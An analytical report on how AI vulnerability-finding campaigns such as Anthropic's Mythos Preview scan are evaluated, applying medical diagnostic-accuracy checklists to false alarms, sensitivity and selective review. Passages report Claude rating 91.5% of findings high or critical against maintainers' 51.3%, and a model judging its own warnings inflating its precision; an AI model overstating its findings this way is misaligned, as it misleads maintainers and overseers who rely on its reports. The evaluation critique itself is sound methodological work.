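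One Firefox bug that Mozilla published would let an attacker who already controlled a web page's process send a wallpaper image to the browser's privileged main process. To get any further, the attacker would need the image decoder to have a flaw, and Mozilla calls that flaw hypothetical. A project with curl's current policy might well have classified this as an ordinary bug.

Mozilla's account is also weaker evidence about false alarms than its count of 271 bugs suggests, because that count includes only bugs Mozilla fixed and so excludes false alarms. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical. The newer system has to write a test case for each suspected bug, which Mozilla says lets it dismiss speculation that nobody can reproduce. That is plausible, but Mozilla doesn't publish how many candidates its engineers rejected.

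Counting CVEs doesn't settle the matter either, because a campaign's total depends on how the projects it searched group bugs under CVE numbers. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and for Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVE numbers. Anthropic lists an opposite case, a single attack on FreeBSD that combines two flaws and has two CVE numbers.

### Judges that share the tool's mistakes

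In the project-scale study, Codex labelled most of the live warnings, including its own. Using a model to judge its own warnings can inflate its measured precision. In an invented example, tools A and B each raise 100 alarms, of which 50 are correct. The judge is the same model as A. It accepts every correct alarm, but it repeats many of A's misreadings, so it also accepts 30 of A's 50 wrong alarms and only 5 of B's. A's precision then appears to be 80% and B's 55%, although both are really 50%.

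The judge could also miss the same real flaws that A misses. If it rejected 20 of B's correct warnings for this reason, B's apparent precision would fall to 35%. Adding more warnings wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same kinds of mistakes on those.

A judge built on a different model is better, though two models may still misread code in the same way. Evaluators can hide which tool made each report and have people recheck a random sample of reports from every tool. They can also measure the judge's errors by mixing in reports they know are wrong, such as a report of an overflow that a patch has already removed.

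The outside firms Anthropic hired don't share Claude's errors in the way a copy of Claude would, and they have to reproduce each issue, not just read about it. But they aren't fully independent, because Anthropic hired them and they start from Claude's report, so they know what they are supposed to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may wrongly mark a finding as true or false.

### What Anthropic's reviewers have not checked

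Even a perfect judge can give a misleading result by checking an unrepresentative part of the findings. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 candidates, and 100 of them come with an input that crashes the program. Reviewers start with those 100 and confirm 95. If 30% of the other 900 are real, the predictive value across all 1,000 is 36.5%, but the only published figure would be 95%.

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is the largest public case of partial checking. In its update of May 22, 2026, Anthropic gave these counts:

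| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that reviewers assessed | 1,752 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Six security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. They deliberately assessed severe findings first, so the 90.6% rate is little evidence about the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings. Anthropic gives no rule for how it picked the 1,752 out of the 6,202. The rate is too high if reviewers began with the findings that were easiest to reproduce, and may be too low if they began with the most alarming claims.

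Because 4,450 of the 6,202 findings are unassessed, the share that is valid could be anywhere from 26% to 97%. It is 26% if every unassessed finding is false (1,587 ÷ 6,202) and 97% if every one is real (6,037 ÷ 6,202). Neither extreme is likely, but the counts alone don't rule them out.

Anthropic projected that the scan was on track to yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which is 62.4% of 6,202. This assumes that the unassessed findings would prove to be high or critical vulnerabilities at the same rate as the assessed ones. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

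A random sample would narrow this range with little extra work. If reviewers assessed 400 of the 4,450 at random and found 90% valid, the 95% interval for the whole group would be about 87% to 93%. Reviewers had already done more than four times that many assessments by May.

#### The November figures

By November 2 the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid. They hadn't reviewed the other 83% of the candidates, so without assumptions about those, the valid share of all candidates could be from 16% to 99%. The May range of 26% to 97% isn't comparable because it covers only findings the model rated high or critical.

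The 94.2% rate also depends on a generous definition. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as the share of reviewed findings that firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because it falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks it is meant to withstand) or because the program doesn't normally reach the faulty code. The overflow behind `handle_request` could count as real under this definition, although no attacker can trigger it.

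Anthropic's reason for the rule is that the firms judge a finding before the maintainers see it, so nobody yet knows what the maintainers will accept. This makes 94.2% a reasonable estimate of how often the firms found a real bug, but not of how often an attacker could use it. In the November curl batch, the share of reports that described a real bug was close to the firms' figure, which is consistent with that reading. Other projects may accept a far larger share of reports as vulnerabilities than curl did.

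Maintainers' verdicts on the reports that did not go through the firms would be a useful check. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, in some cases at their request, and these may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. It also shows that maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, which means only that they had replied.

### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April. It sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that knowing which vulnerabilities are dangerous matters more than finding many of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) bases its argument mostly on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

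#### Few fixes

VulnCheck found only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had risen by nearly 12,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's figure as the number of vulnerabilities fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the same date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count therefore rose by 208 in the period when VulnCheck's rose by 15.

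One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic withholds a finding's details for some time after a patch. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, suspects that an AI helps to maintain the ledger without enough human review. Until Anthropic reconciles the two lists, outsiders can't tell which is more accurate. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it weird that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objecting that Anthropic was withholding details.

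Even 629 is only 12% of the reports sent to maintainers. Anthropic attributes the slow pace to the human work involved, not to bad findings. In May it said that the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun, that some projects patch without an announcement, and that several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic again named human validation as the bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), when only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates had been reviewed.

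Stenberg, who has called the excitement about Mythos primarily marketing, independently supports the point about workload. He writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. A low number of fixes is therefore weak evidence that the findings are false, though the shortage of reviewers doesn't show that the unreviewed ones are true. The backlog is also growing. By June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, leaving about 21,400, which Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* would take 2.4 years to clear. By November, about 32,900 were waiting.

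KIberblick, a German website, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and judged only part of the criticism sound. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair.

#### Withdrawals and duplicates

The ledger listed 419 findings as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates, and VulnCheck asks how the true positive rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% at the same time. Duplicates make up about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. VulnCheck gets 4.4% because it divides them by all 37,966 candidates, although only findings in the ledger can be marked as duplicates.

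Under Anthropic's glossary, a ledger entry becomes a duplicate if it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This doesn't support VulnCheck's interpretation of the duplicates as flaws that somebody else found while Anthropic's reports were waiting. A withdrawal isn't necessarily an error either, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the issue was already known or if an edit to its details created a new entry.

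Even if all 419 withdrawn findings were false alarms that the firms had wrongly accepted, the 94.2% rate would fall only to 88%. If all 1,654 duplicates were also among the accepted findings, removing them from both the valid and the reviewed counts would lower the rate further, to 83%. The duplicates affect the headline number of candidates more, because it may contain many repeats. After finding the duplicates, Anthropic revised three totals down, including the number of reports sent to maintainers.

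VulnCheck also cites curl, where it counted 34 published reports, of which 19 had been rejected, six confirmed as vulnerabilities, and nine left undecided. Once the maintainers had judged all 45 reports, they had confirmed a total of five vulnerabilities, so they had apparently changed their minds about at least one. Most of the rejected reports described real bugs, so they contradict Anthropic's rate only if "true positive" means a vulnerability.

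#### Inflated severity

The criticism of Claude's severity ratings is better founded. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures also support the criticism. In May, the firms confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% of the valid findings. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement in April, but from a much smaller sample.

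The gap of 40 percentage points probably overstates Claude's general tendency to overestimate severity. Anthropic reports findings with high ratings first, and a finding is more likely to be in that group if Claude overestimated its severity than if Claude underestimated it. A random sample would include both kinds of error.

VulnCheck's last measure is exploitation. Of the 442 CVEs VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, it knows of attacks on two. That is some evidence of how urgent the flaws were, but a poor test of whether they were real. Attackers choose their targets for many reasons, and the people who find a flaw have succeeded if it is patched before attackers learn of it.

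### What a 90% predictive value would imply

Suppose 90% of a pipeline's alarms are correct in the 50,000-function program, where one function in 1,000 is vulnerable. An alarm then raises the odds that a function is vulnerable from 1:999 to 9:1, so the likelihood ratio is 9 × 999, or about 9,000. If the pipeline finds 90% of the vulnerabilities, its false positive rate is 0.9 ÷ 9,000, or 0.01%. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 vulnerable functions and wrongly flags five of the 49,950 safe ones.

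The table repeats the calculation for the lowest predictive values that Anthropic's May counts allow.

| Assumption | Predictive value | Likelihood ratio | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassessed findings are as good as assessed ones | 90% | 8,991 | 0.01% |
| All unassessed high or critical findings are false | 26% | 351 | 0.26% |
| All candidates are false except the 1,587 judged valid | 7% | 75 | 1.2% |

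Snippet tests produce much higher false positive rates than even the most pessimistic row in the table. GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the safe samples in AWS's benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 54% of the patched functions in SBVUL. The table's exact figures depend on the assumed base rate, however. If 2% of functions were vulnerable, a predictive value of 90% would require a false positive rate of 0.2%.

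The number of candidates supports the same conclusion without relying on any reviewer. Anthropic's scan produced about 23 candidates per project. If the projects averaged 10,000 functions and every candidate were false, the pipeline would have wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of functions.

This doesn't mean the model's judgement is a thousand times better than in the snippet tests. Most code in a project looks less suspicious than the safe samples in those tests, and running the program removes many false alarms. A function that no agent examined also counts as unflagged, so a pipeline can achieve a very low false positive rate partly by ignoring most of the code.

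Pipelines with the same predictive value can therefore differ in sensitivity. A pipeline that finds 45 of the program's 50 vulnerabilities and raises five false alarms has a predictive value of 90%, and so does one that finds nine and raises one false alarm.

### Estimating what the search missed

Nobody can measure the sensitivity of a campaign on real software, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the software contained. The number of finds doesn't measure it either, since that also rises when people search more. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that new high and critical CVEs across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its model, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the increase came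 from a better model and how much from more spending.

Mozilla's results have the same ambiguity. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had for Firefox 148, but Mozilla had also greatly improved the system around the model, and it credits both changes.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview is probably better at discovery because it produces fewer false positives and judges severity better. The evidence for fewer false positives is thin. Epoch AI cites Cloudflare, which considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account gives no figures. It also cites curl, where it counts four of the five reported vulnerabilities as false positives, including one that was an ordinary bug, and then reports that the maintainers saw few false positives. These two statements use different standards, because the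 count covers only vulnerabilities, while Stenberg's remark was about bugs of any kind. Mythos Preview may well judge severity better than earlier models and still overrate its findings.

#### Flaws that others find later

Epoch AI also inferred from the single vulnerability Mythos found in curl that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos would otherwise have found. But by late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, presumably including that one. If all twelve were in the code that Mythos scanned on or before May 6, the scan found at most one in twelve.

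The share is given as "at most" because flaws still undiscovered would lower it further. Developers may have fixed a few of the twelve just before the scan, in which case the scanned code did not contain them. But the curl team works out when each vulnerability entered the code, so an evaluator could check every later CVE against the scanned version and correct the figure. The result would still describe only one scan of one codebase, and the cost of that scan is unknown.

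This method gets better with time only if people keep looking for vulnerabilities. If nobody else examines a project, no later discoveries will show what a search missed, so even a poor search would appear to have found everything.

#### Overlap between searchers

Independent searches of the same code allow an earlier estimate. Garrity found that other people had patched 18 of the 202 fixed flaws then listed in Anthropic's ledger, or roughly 9%, before Anthropic reported them. AISLE had found one of these, a flaw in OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

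The 9% is the share of Anthropic's finds that other searchers also found, so it is a rough estimate of those searchers' sensitivity. Estimating Anthropic's sensitivity requires the share of other searchers' finds that Anthropic already had. If outside researchers reported 200 vulnerabilities in the scanned projects and 60 matched earlier candidates from Claude, the estimate would be 30%.

Anthropic's ledger could make such a comparison verifiable. For each finding, Anthropic lists a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, before it publishes the details. Anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the description. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, so the comparison should use the date each hash first appeared in public. The ledger also covers less than a fifth of the candidates, so Anthropic would have to search the rest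 itself.

The estimate would probably be too high, since AI tools tend to find the same flaws. A comparison using vulnerabilities that people had found without AI would be more convincing, but those are becoming harder to identify.

#### Planted flaws

An evaluator could apply the planted-flaw method to such a campaign by adding 60 vulnerabilities to private copies of several projects and running the same pipeline on those copies with the same budget per project. If the pipeline found 45 of the 60, its sensitivity to the planted flaws would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 85%.

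The simplest way to plant a realistic flaw is to undo a recent fix. The fix must not be in the model's training data, and the agents must not have access to the public version of the code, because comparing it with the test version would reveal the change. Undone fixes represent only flaws that somebody has already found. To test for harder ones, experts would have to invent vulnerabilities that depend on several distant parts of a program, and the estimate would then depend on how closely these resemble the flaws that nobody has found yet.

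## What standards for medical tests would require

Medicine has a published checklist, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), for studies that measure how often a test is right. A group of researchers and journal editors first issued it in 2003. An updated version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), explains that such studies often left out crucial information, such as how the researchers had recruited the patients and whether all of them appeared in the final analysis. Readers then couldn't judge whether a test that did well in a study would also do well in an ordinary clinic.

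STARD's terms apply fairly easily to code. The index test is the test under evaluation, here a model or a pipeline. The target condition is what the test should detect, here a vulnerability. The term "reference standard" means the same in both fields.

In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) examined 487 studies of medical tests. Only one had all 13 of the design features they looked for. Only 17% gave a confidence interval or standard error for the test's accuracy, and fewer than half gave any information about uninterpretable results.

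### Clear cases and healthy controls

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how well a test works if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Suppose researchers try a cancer test on patients with large tumours and on healthy students. The test will probably do well on both, but doctors will use it on people with small tumours and on people whose other illnesses look like cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as "the healthiest of the healthy". Choosing severe cases inflates the test's sensitivity, while choosing healthy controls inflates its specificity.

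Later researchers measured the inflation with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition divided by the odds among people without it. A test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the odds are 4 to 1 among the sick and 1 to 4 among the healthy, so the ratio is 16.

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) analysed 184 studies, and Rutjes and colleagues did the same with a different set. The table shows how many times higher the diagnostic odds ratio was in studies with each design than in comparable studies without it. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the last column gives a rough equivalent for code.

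| Design | Lijmer | Rutjes | Equivalent for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of patients and controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3), severe cases and healthy controls only | Famous flaws and harmless functions |
| Different reference standards for different people | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | Experts check alarms, but unflagged code counts as safe |
| Assessors not blinded | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) | Reviewers read the AI's explanation first |
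| Patients not enrolled one after another | – | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | The evaluator picks the projects |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | A filter sees only suspicious code |

A threefold inflation is large enough to make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have about 87% of each. The estimate of 4.9 is much weaker evidence, because it comes from only five studies and its interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. In the same analysis, studies that recruited patients and controls separately in less extreme ways had a ratio of 1.1, so the inflation seems to depend on how unrepresentative the two groups are.

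The choice of safe examples can matter even more in tests on code, as Ding and colleagues' results showed in the gap between ordinary functions and patched twins. Healthy controls mislead in the cancer example because doctors use the test on people with symptoms. But an AI that scans a whole codebase is closer to a screening programme, which tests everybody, so ordinary functions are the right controls for it.

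The safe code that belongs in an evaluation depends on what the AI is for. A filter that rechecks another model's alarms needs different controls, because it never receives the easy cases. Rutjes and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the 0.5 in the last row. Doctors may treat patients who most obviously have the disease without the test and never refer those least likely to have it, which leaves the hard cases.

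### The checklist and its later versions

STARD 2015 has 30 items and applies to all kinds of medical tests. Several items added in 2015 address selective or over-optimistic reporting. Researchers should state their hypotheses, their intended sample size, where they registered the study, and where readers can find the full protocol. Bossuyt and colleagues also stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had.

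*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the list for AI in medicine with 18 new or modified items, developed after consulting more than 240 people. The checklist covers who labelled the data and with what experience, any commercial interests, and whether others can audit stored outputs. It also covers whether the condition is distributed in the dataset as it would be in the population the test is meant for. Many vulnerability benchmarks lack this match, because half of their samples are vulnerable.

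STARD tells researchers what to publish. A companion tool, QUADAS, helps reviewers judge how far the design may have biased the result. *Accuracy of i-Scan for Optical Diagnosis of Colonic Polyps*, a review that used its second version, QUADAS-2, lists the four areas that reviewers rate for bias:

- patient selection
- the index test
- the reference standard
- flow and timing, which includes whether every patient received the reference standard

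*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) updated the tool in February 2026. Its four areas are now participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers also now rate each accuracy estimate separately, not the study as a whole. Separate ratings would suit AISLE's article on small models, because its test on vulnerable code only, its decoy without a matched counterpart and its paired rerun have different weaknesses.

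QUADAS-3 reviewers also begin by describing an ideal trial. For a codebase scanner, this might mean choosing projects at random from those the scanner is meant for and running the scanner as a customer would. Experts who hadn't seen its output would then examine every function. This would be impractical for a large codebase, but each way a real evaluation departs from the ideal is a possible source of bias.

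### Translating the items for code

No version of STARD for AI vulnerability discovery appears to have been published, so the middle column of the next table is a proposal adapted from STARD 2015 and STARD-AI. No standards body has adopted it. The last column applies the proposal to Anthropic's May 2026 claim that 90.6% of the high or critical findings reviewers assessed were valid.

| Item | What an evaluator should publish | Anthropic's claim |
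|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the AI, on what code, and what happens after an alarm | Reported: scans of open-source projects, with reports to maintainers |
| Sampling | How the evaluator chose projects, files and functions, how many there were, and the expected base rate | Partly: more than 1,000 projects, but no count of files or functions |
| Index test | Exact model, date, prompts, hints, tools, budget and number of runs | Partly: the model and general method, but no total of runs or cost for the scan |
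| Threshold | What counts as an alarm and as a match to a known flaw, fixed before the test | Partly: the model's own severity rating defines the group, with no date for the rule |
| Reference standard | Who or what decides that a flaw is real, and by which definition | Reported: mostly outside firms, which reproduce each issue |
| Blinding | What the judges knew about the AI's verdict | Reported: the firms start from the AI's report |
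| Flow diagram | The number of units at each stage, from code scanned to flaws confirmed | Partly: counts begin with candidates |
| Two-by-two table | All four counts, with intervals for the rates | Missing: no counts for unflagged code |
| Unclear and missing results | Time-outs, refusals, disputed findings and unreviewed candidates | Partly: the number unassessed, but no rule for choosing the rest |
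| Subgroups | Results by programming language and type of flaw | Missing: the counts separate findings only by severity |
| Registration | A public plan that predates the run | Missing: the ledger commits to findings, not to a study plan |
| Funding | Who paid, and what they sell | Reported: Anthropic hired the firms and sells the model |

Anthropic's claim meets four of the twelve items fully and five in part. The missing items matter more than the score. The 90.6% has a 95% interval of about 89% to 92%, but readers can't calculate sensitivity or a false positive rate without counts for unflagged code.

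The row on blinding counts as reported, even though the firms were not blinded, because STARD is a standard for disclosure. A study can follow it fully and still have a poor design. In fairness to Anthropic, it ran the scan to get flaws fixed, not to measure accuracy, and many companies publish only their successes.

One STARD item is the time between the index test and the reference standard. A patient may recover during that time, just as a developer may fix a flaw between the AI's scan and the review. Reviewers therefore have to judge the version that the AI scanned.

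#### A flow diagram for a scan

STARD's flow diagram accounts for every patient, including those who drop out. A flow diagram for code has to start with the whole codebase, because an AI may never open most of the files. Suppose a pipeline ranks the files of the 50,000-function program and opens those that look promising. The opened files hold 20,000 functions, including 40 of the 50 vulnerable ones. The detector has its usual 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and reviewers pick flagged functions at random until they run out of time.

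| Stage | Functions | Left behind |
|---|---|---|
| In the codebase | 50,000 | – |
| In files the AI opened | 20,000 | 30,000 never examined |
| Flagged | 1,034 | 18,966 judged safe |
| Reviewed | 600 | 434 not reviewed |
| Confirmed | 21 | 560 rejected, 19 undecided |

The detector flagged 36 vulnerable functions. An evaluator who counts only the vulnerable functions in the opened files would report a sensitivity of 90%, but the pipeline caught only 72% of those in the whole program. The positive predictive value is 3.5% if all 19 undecided findings are false and 6.7% if all are real, so an evaluator who drops them without saying so hides an almost twofold range.

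Medical researchers can apply the reference standard to a random sample of people who tested negative to estimate how many cases the test missed. This works badly when missed cases are very rare. If the detector reads the entire program, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged functions has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five vulnerable ones it missed. Planting flaws in the code is therefore a more practical way to estimate how many the detector misses.

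### What AI evaluators already ask for

The nearest existing standard for dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it with advice from 23 experts, for the reports that AI companies publish alongside new models, and they consider it relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. Much of their checklist would be useful there without changes. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders.

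But STREAM has no item on false alarms, so a company could meet every item in a cyber evaluation without showing its model any safe functions. An extension for vulnerability discovery would need STARD's two-by-two table and a description of the safe code.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, propose another checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items covering details such as the model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools. They argue that STARD-AI doesn't apply to the usual capability evaluation, where researchers try a ready-made model on a practical task. That is reasonable for a task like drafting a contract, which has no target condition to detect. Deciding whether code contains a vulnerability is much closer to diagnosis, so STARD's items on sampling and reference standards do apply. VERSIO-AI would add details about the model that a checklist written for medical tests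 lacks.

Current practice falls well short of either standard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the system cards that companies publish with their models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some evaluators and companies publish more elsewhere. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

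Accounts of cyber capability vary in what they omit. In its technical account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the number and cost of its runs on OpenBSD, which many accounts leave out. The published figures for OpenAI's Linux search include a count at each stage and the average cost of an exploitable flaw. Neither source includes a sensitivity or a false positive rate. AWS published both rates for twelve models, but it measured them on samples it had selected to be difficult. Each of the three sources is informative, but a reader can't compare them.

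Government bodies have also begun to publish advice. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state each evaluation's purpose and document their metrics, datasets and procedures. These recommendations match STARD's items on intended use and methods, but they are written for AI evaluations in general.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

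#### Patients are easier to count than code

A clinic can calculate a base rate by counting patients, but the base rate of vulnerable code depends on which unit of code is counted. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the unit before the test and also publishing the number of false alarms per 100,000 lines, which doesn't require deciding where one safe unit ends and the next begins. Radiologists have a similar problem when one scan may contain several tumours, and some studies count false marks per image.

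The unknown base rate is a harder problem. Medical researchers also study rare conditions, and Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe having to recruit cases and controls separately for a study of hearing tests at school entry because prevalence was low. Such a design doesn't give predictive values directly.

*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes a better method. Researchers define and count a full group of patients, then test all or many of those who have the disease and a random sample of those who don't. Because they know what share of the patients without the disease they sampled, they can scale the results up to the full group. In simulations with patients suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein, the average estimates were similar to those from the full group.

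For the 50,000-function program, an evaluator could test all 50 vulnerable functions and 500 random safe ones. The example detector would flag about 45 of the vulnerable functions and 25 of the safe ones. Each sampled safe function represents 99.9 in the program, so the estimate is 2,498 false alarms and a predictive value of 1.8%, the same as a full scan would give. The evaluator would need 550 verdicts instead of 50,000, but the interval would be wider, because 25 alarms in 500 functions are compatible with a predictive value from about 1.2% to 2.7%.

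This works only if the evaluator knows which functions are vulnerable. If there may be undiscovered flaws, a report should give the predictive value for several plausible base rates.

#### Findings from one project are alike

Findings from the same project often share a cause, as CodeQL's thousands of similar warnings about gpac did, so an ordinary confidence interval for them is too narrow.

Findings from the same project can be correlated, as can results from patients at the same hospital, so they give less information than the same number of independent findings. The usual correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of findings from each project and r is the correlation between findings within a project. Suppose reviewers check 500 findings, ten from each of 50 projects, and 90% are right. If the correlation is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, and the 500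 findings give about as much information as 135 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 2.6 percentage points to 5.1.

Evaluators who don't know the correlation can resample whole projects, as Cichoń and Dmitruk kept twins together. Adding projects also helps far more than adding findings from the same projects. This objection is therefore a reason to report the number of projects and the results for each, not a reason to avoid STARD.

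#### The model may have seen the answer

Under STARD, studies should report whether the people who read the index test already knew the result of the reference standard. A model trained on a published patch is in a similar position to a radiologist who has read the patient's biopsy report. A hospital can withhold that report from the radiologist, but a model's developer may not know whether the patch was in the training data.

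Evaluators can publish the model's training cut-off and the date each fix became public, then report separate scores for flaws fixed before and after the cut-off. If a model gets 60% of the earlier pairs right and 40% of the later ones, memory may explain part of the gap, though the later flaws may also be harder. Evaluators also have to keep agents from looking up the fix online, or publish a log of what the agents opened.

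If the training cut-off is unknown, nobody can be confident that the model was blinded. The report should list blinding as unclear, as medical reviewers would for a study that didn't describe it.

#### Results go out of date quickly

Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, on a capability index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave the evaluation date.

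This objection is partly right, because a checklist can't keep an old result current. By the time reviewers approve a careful study, the company may no longer offer the model. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the UK AI Security Institute treats a benchmark result as a snapshot. A vulnerability study should include the same warning in its title or abstract, along with the model's name and the date.

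Software tests are easier to repeat than medical ones. Repeating a medical study usually means recruiting patients again, but an evaluator can keep the same functions, prompts and expert verdicts and run a new model in hours. Establishing which code is vulnerable is slow, but the evaluator can reuse the results for many models if the test stays private enough that later models don't train on it. A function labeled safe needs rechecking whenever a new model's output gives a convincing reason to doubt the label.

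#### Some findings have to stay secret

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so researchers can't disclose everything at the time of the study. But most of STARD's items don't require those details. Researchers can report the total numbers of true and false alarms, the number of projects, and the rule for choosing which candidates to review without revealing any flaw. Counts for a single named project are more sensitive, since attackers may use them to decide where to look.

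McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement. The third party could check a random sample of the undisclosed findings and confirm the counts. Hashes like those in Anthropic's ledger would later let outsiders verify that nobody had rewritten a finding.

A company might also refuse to publish disappointing results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators working inside AI companies, considers an agreement that lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that a result was missing. The arrangement is weaker than medical registration, but it would expose a company that published only its successful tests.

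Outsiders can't recheck the individual verdicts until patches are out, and a fixed date for releasing the verdicts may not give some maintainers enough time to patch. The evaluator can publish each planned disclosure date and the number of findings still secret, but readers will have to trust the reviewer in the meantime.

#### Looking for the upper limit

A diagnostic study measures how a test performs in normal use, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to know the most a model can do with good tools, many attempts and skilled help. If a model once takes over a well-defended machine unaided, its average accuracy on safe functions has little bearing on that finding. STARD's central measures are therefore the wrong ones for claims about the most a model can do.

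The evaluator still has to report the test conditions, including the number of attempts, the budget, any human help and whether safeguards were active. STREAM covers much of this and recommends representative statistics such as the mean and the maximum.

Claims that a model *cannot* do something need much more evidence. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, three times as many as the attacker. A well-funded attacker may also have better prompts and tools than the evaluator, and repeating the evaluator's test cannot rule that out.

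A company often makes both kinds of claim about the same model. It may present a spectacular exploit as evidence of danger and then sell the model as a scanner for ordinary code. The exploit supports the claim about danger, but buyers of the scanner need to know its error rates.

### Whether a checklist changes anything

Medical reporting has improved slowly since STARD appeared. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items after the 2003 version, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.2. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* scored 66 studies and found a median of 18.0 out of 29 items for those published in 2015 and 19.5 for those from 2019.

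Results for particular fields and items are uneven. The figures for heart scans below come from *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, and the figures for a radiology journal from *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?*

| What the researchers measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
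| Adherence in heart MRI studies, before and after STARD | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| Adherence in heart CT studies, before and after STARD | 61.6% | 79.0% |
| Adherence in SPECT studies (another type of heart scan), before and after STARD | 71.9% | 71.5% |
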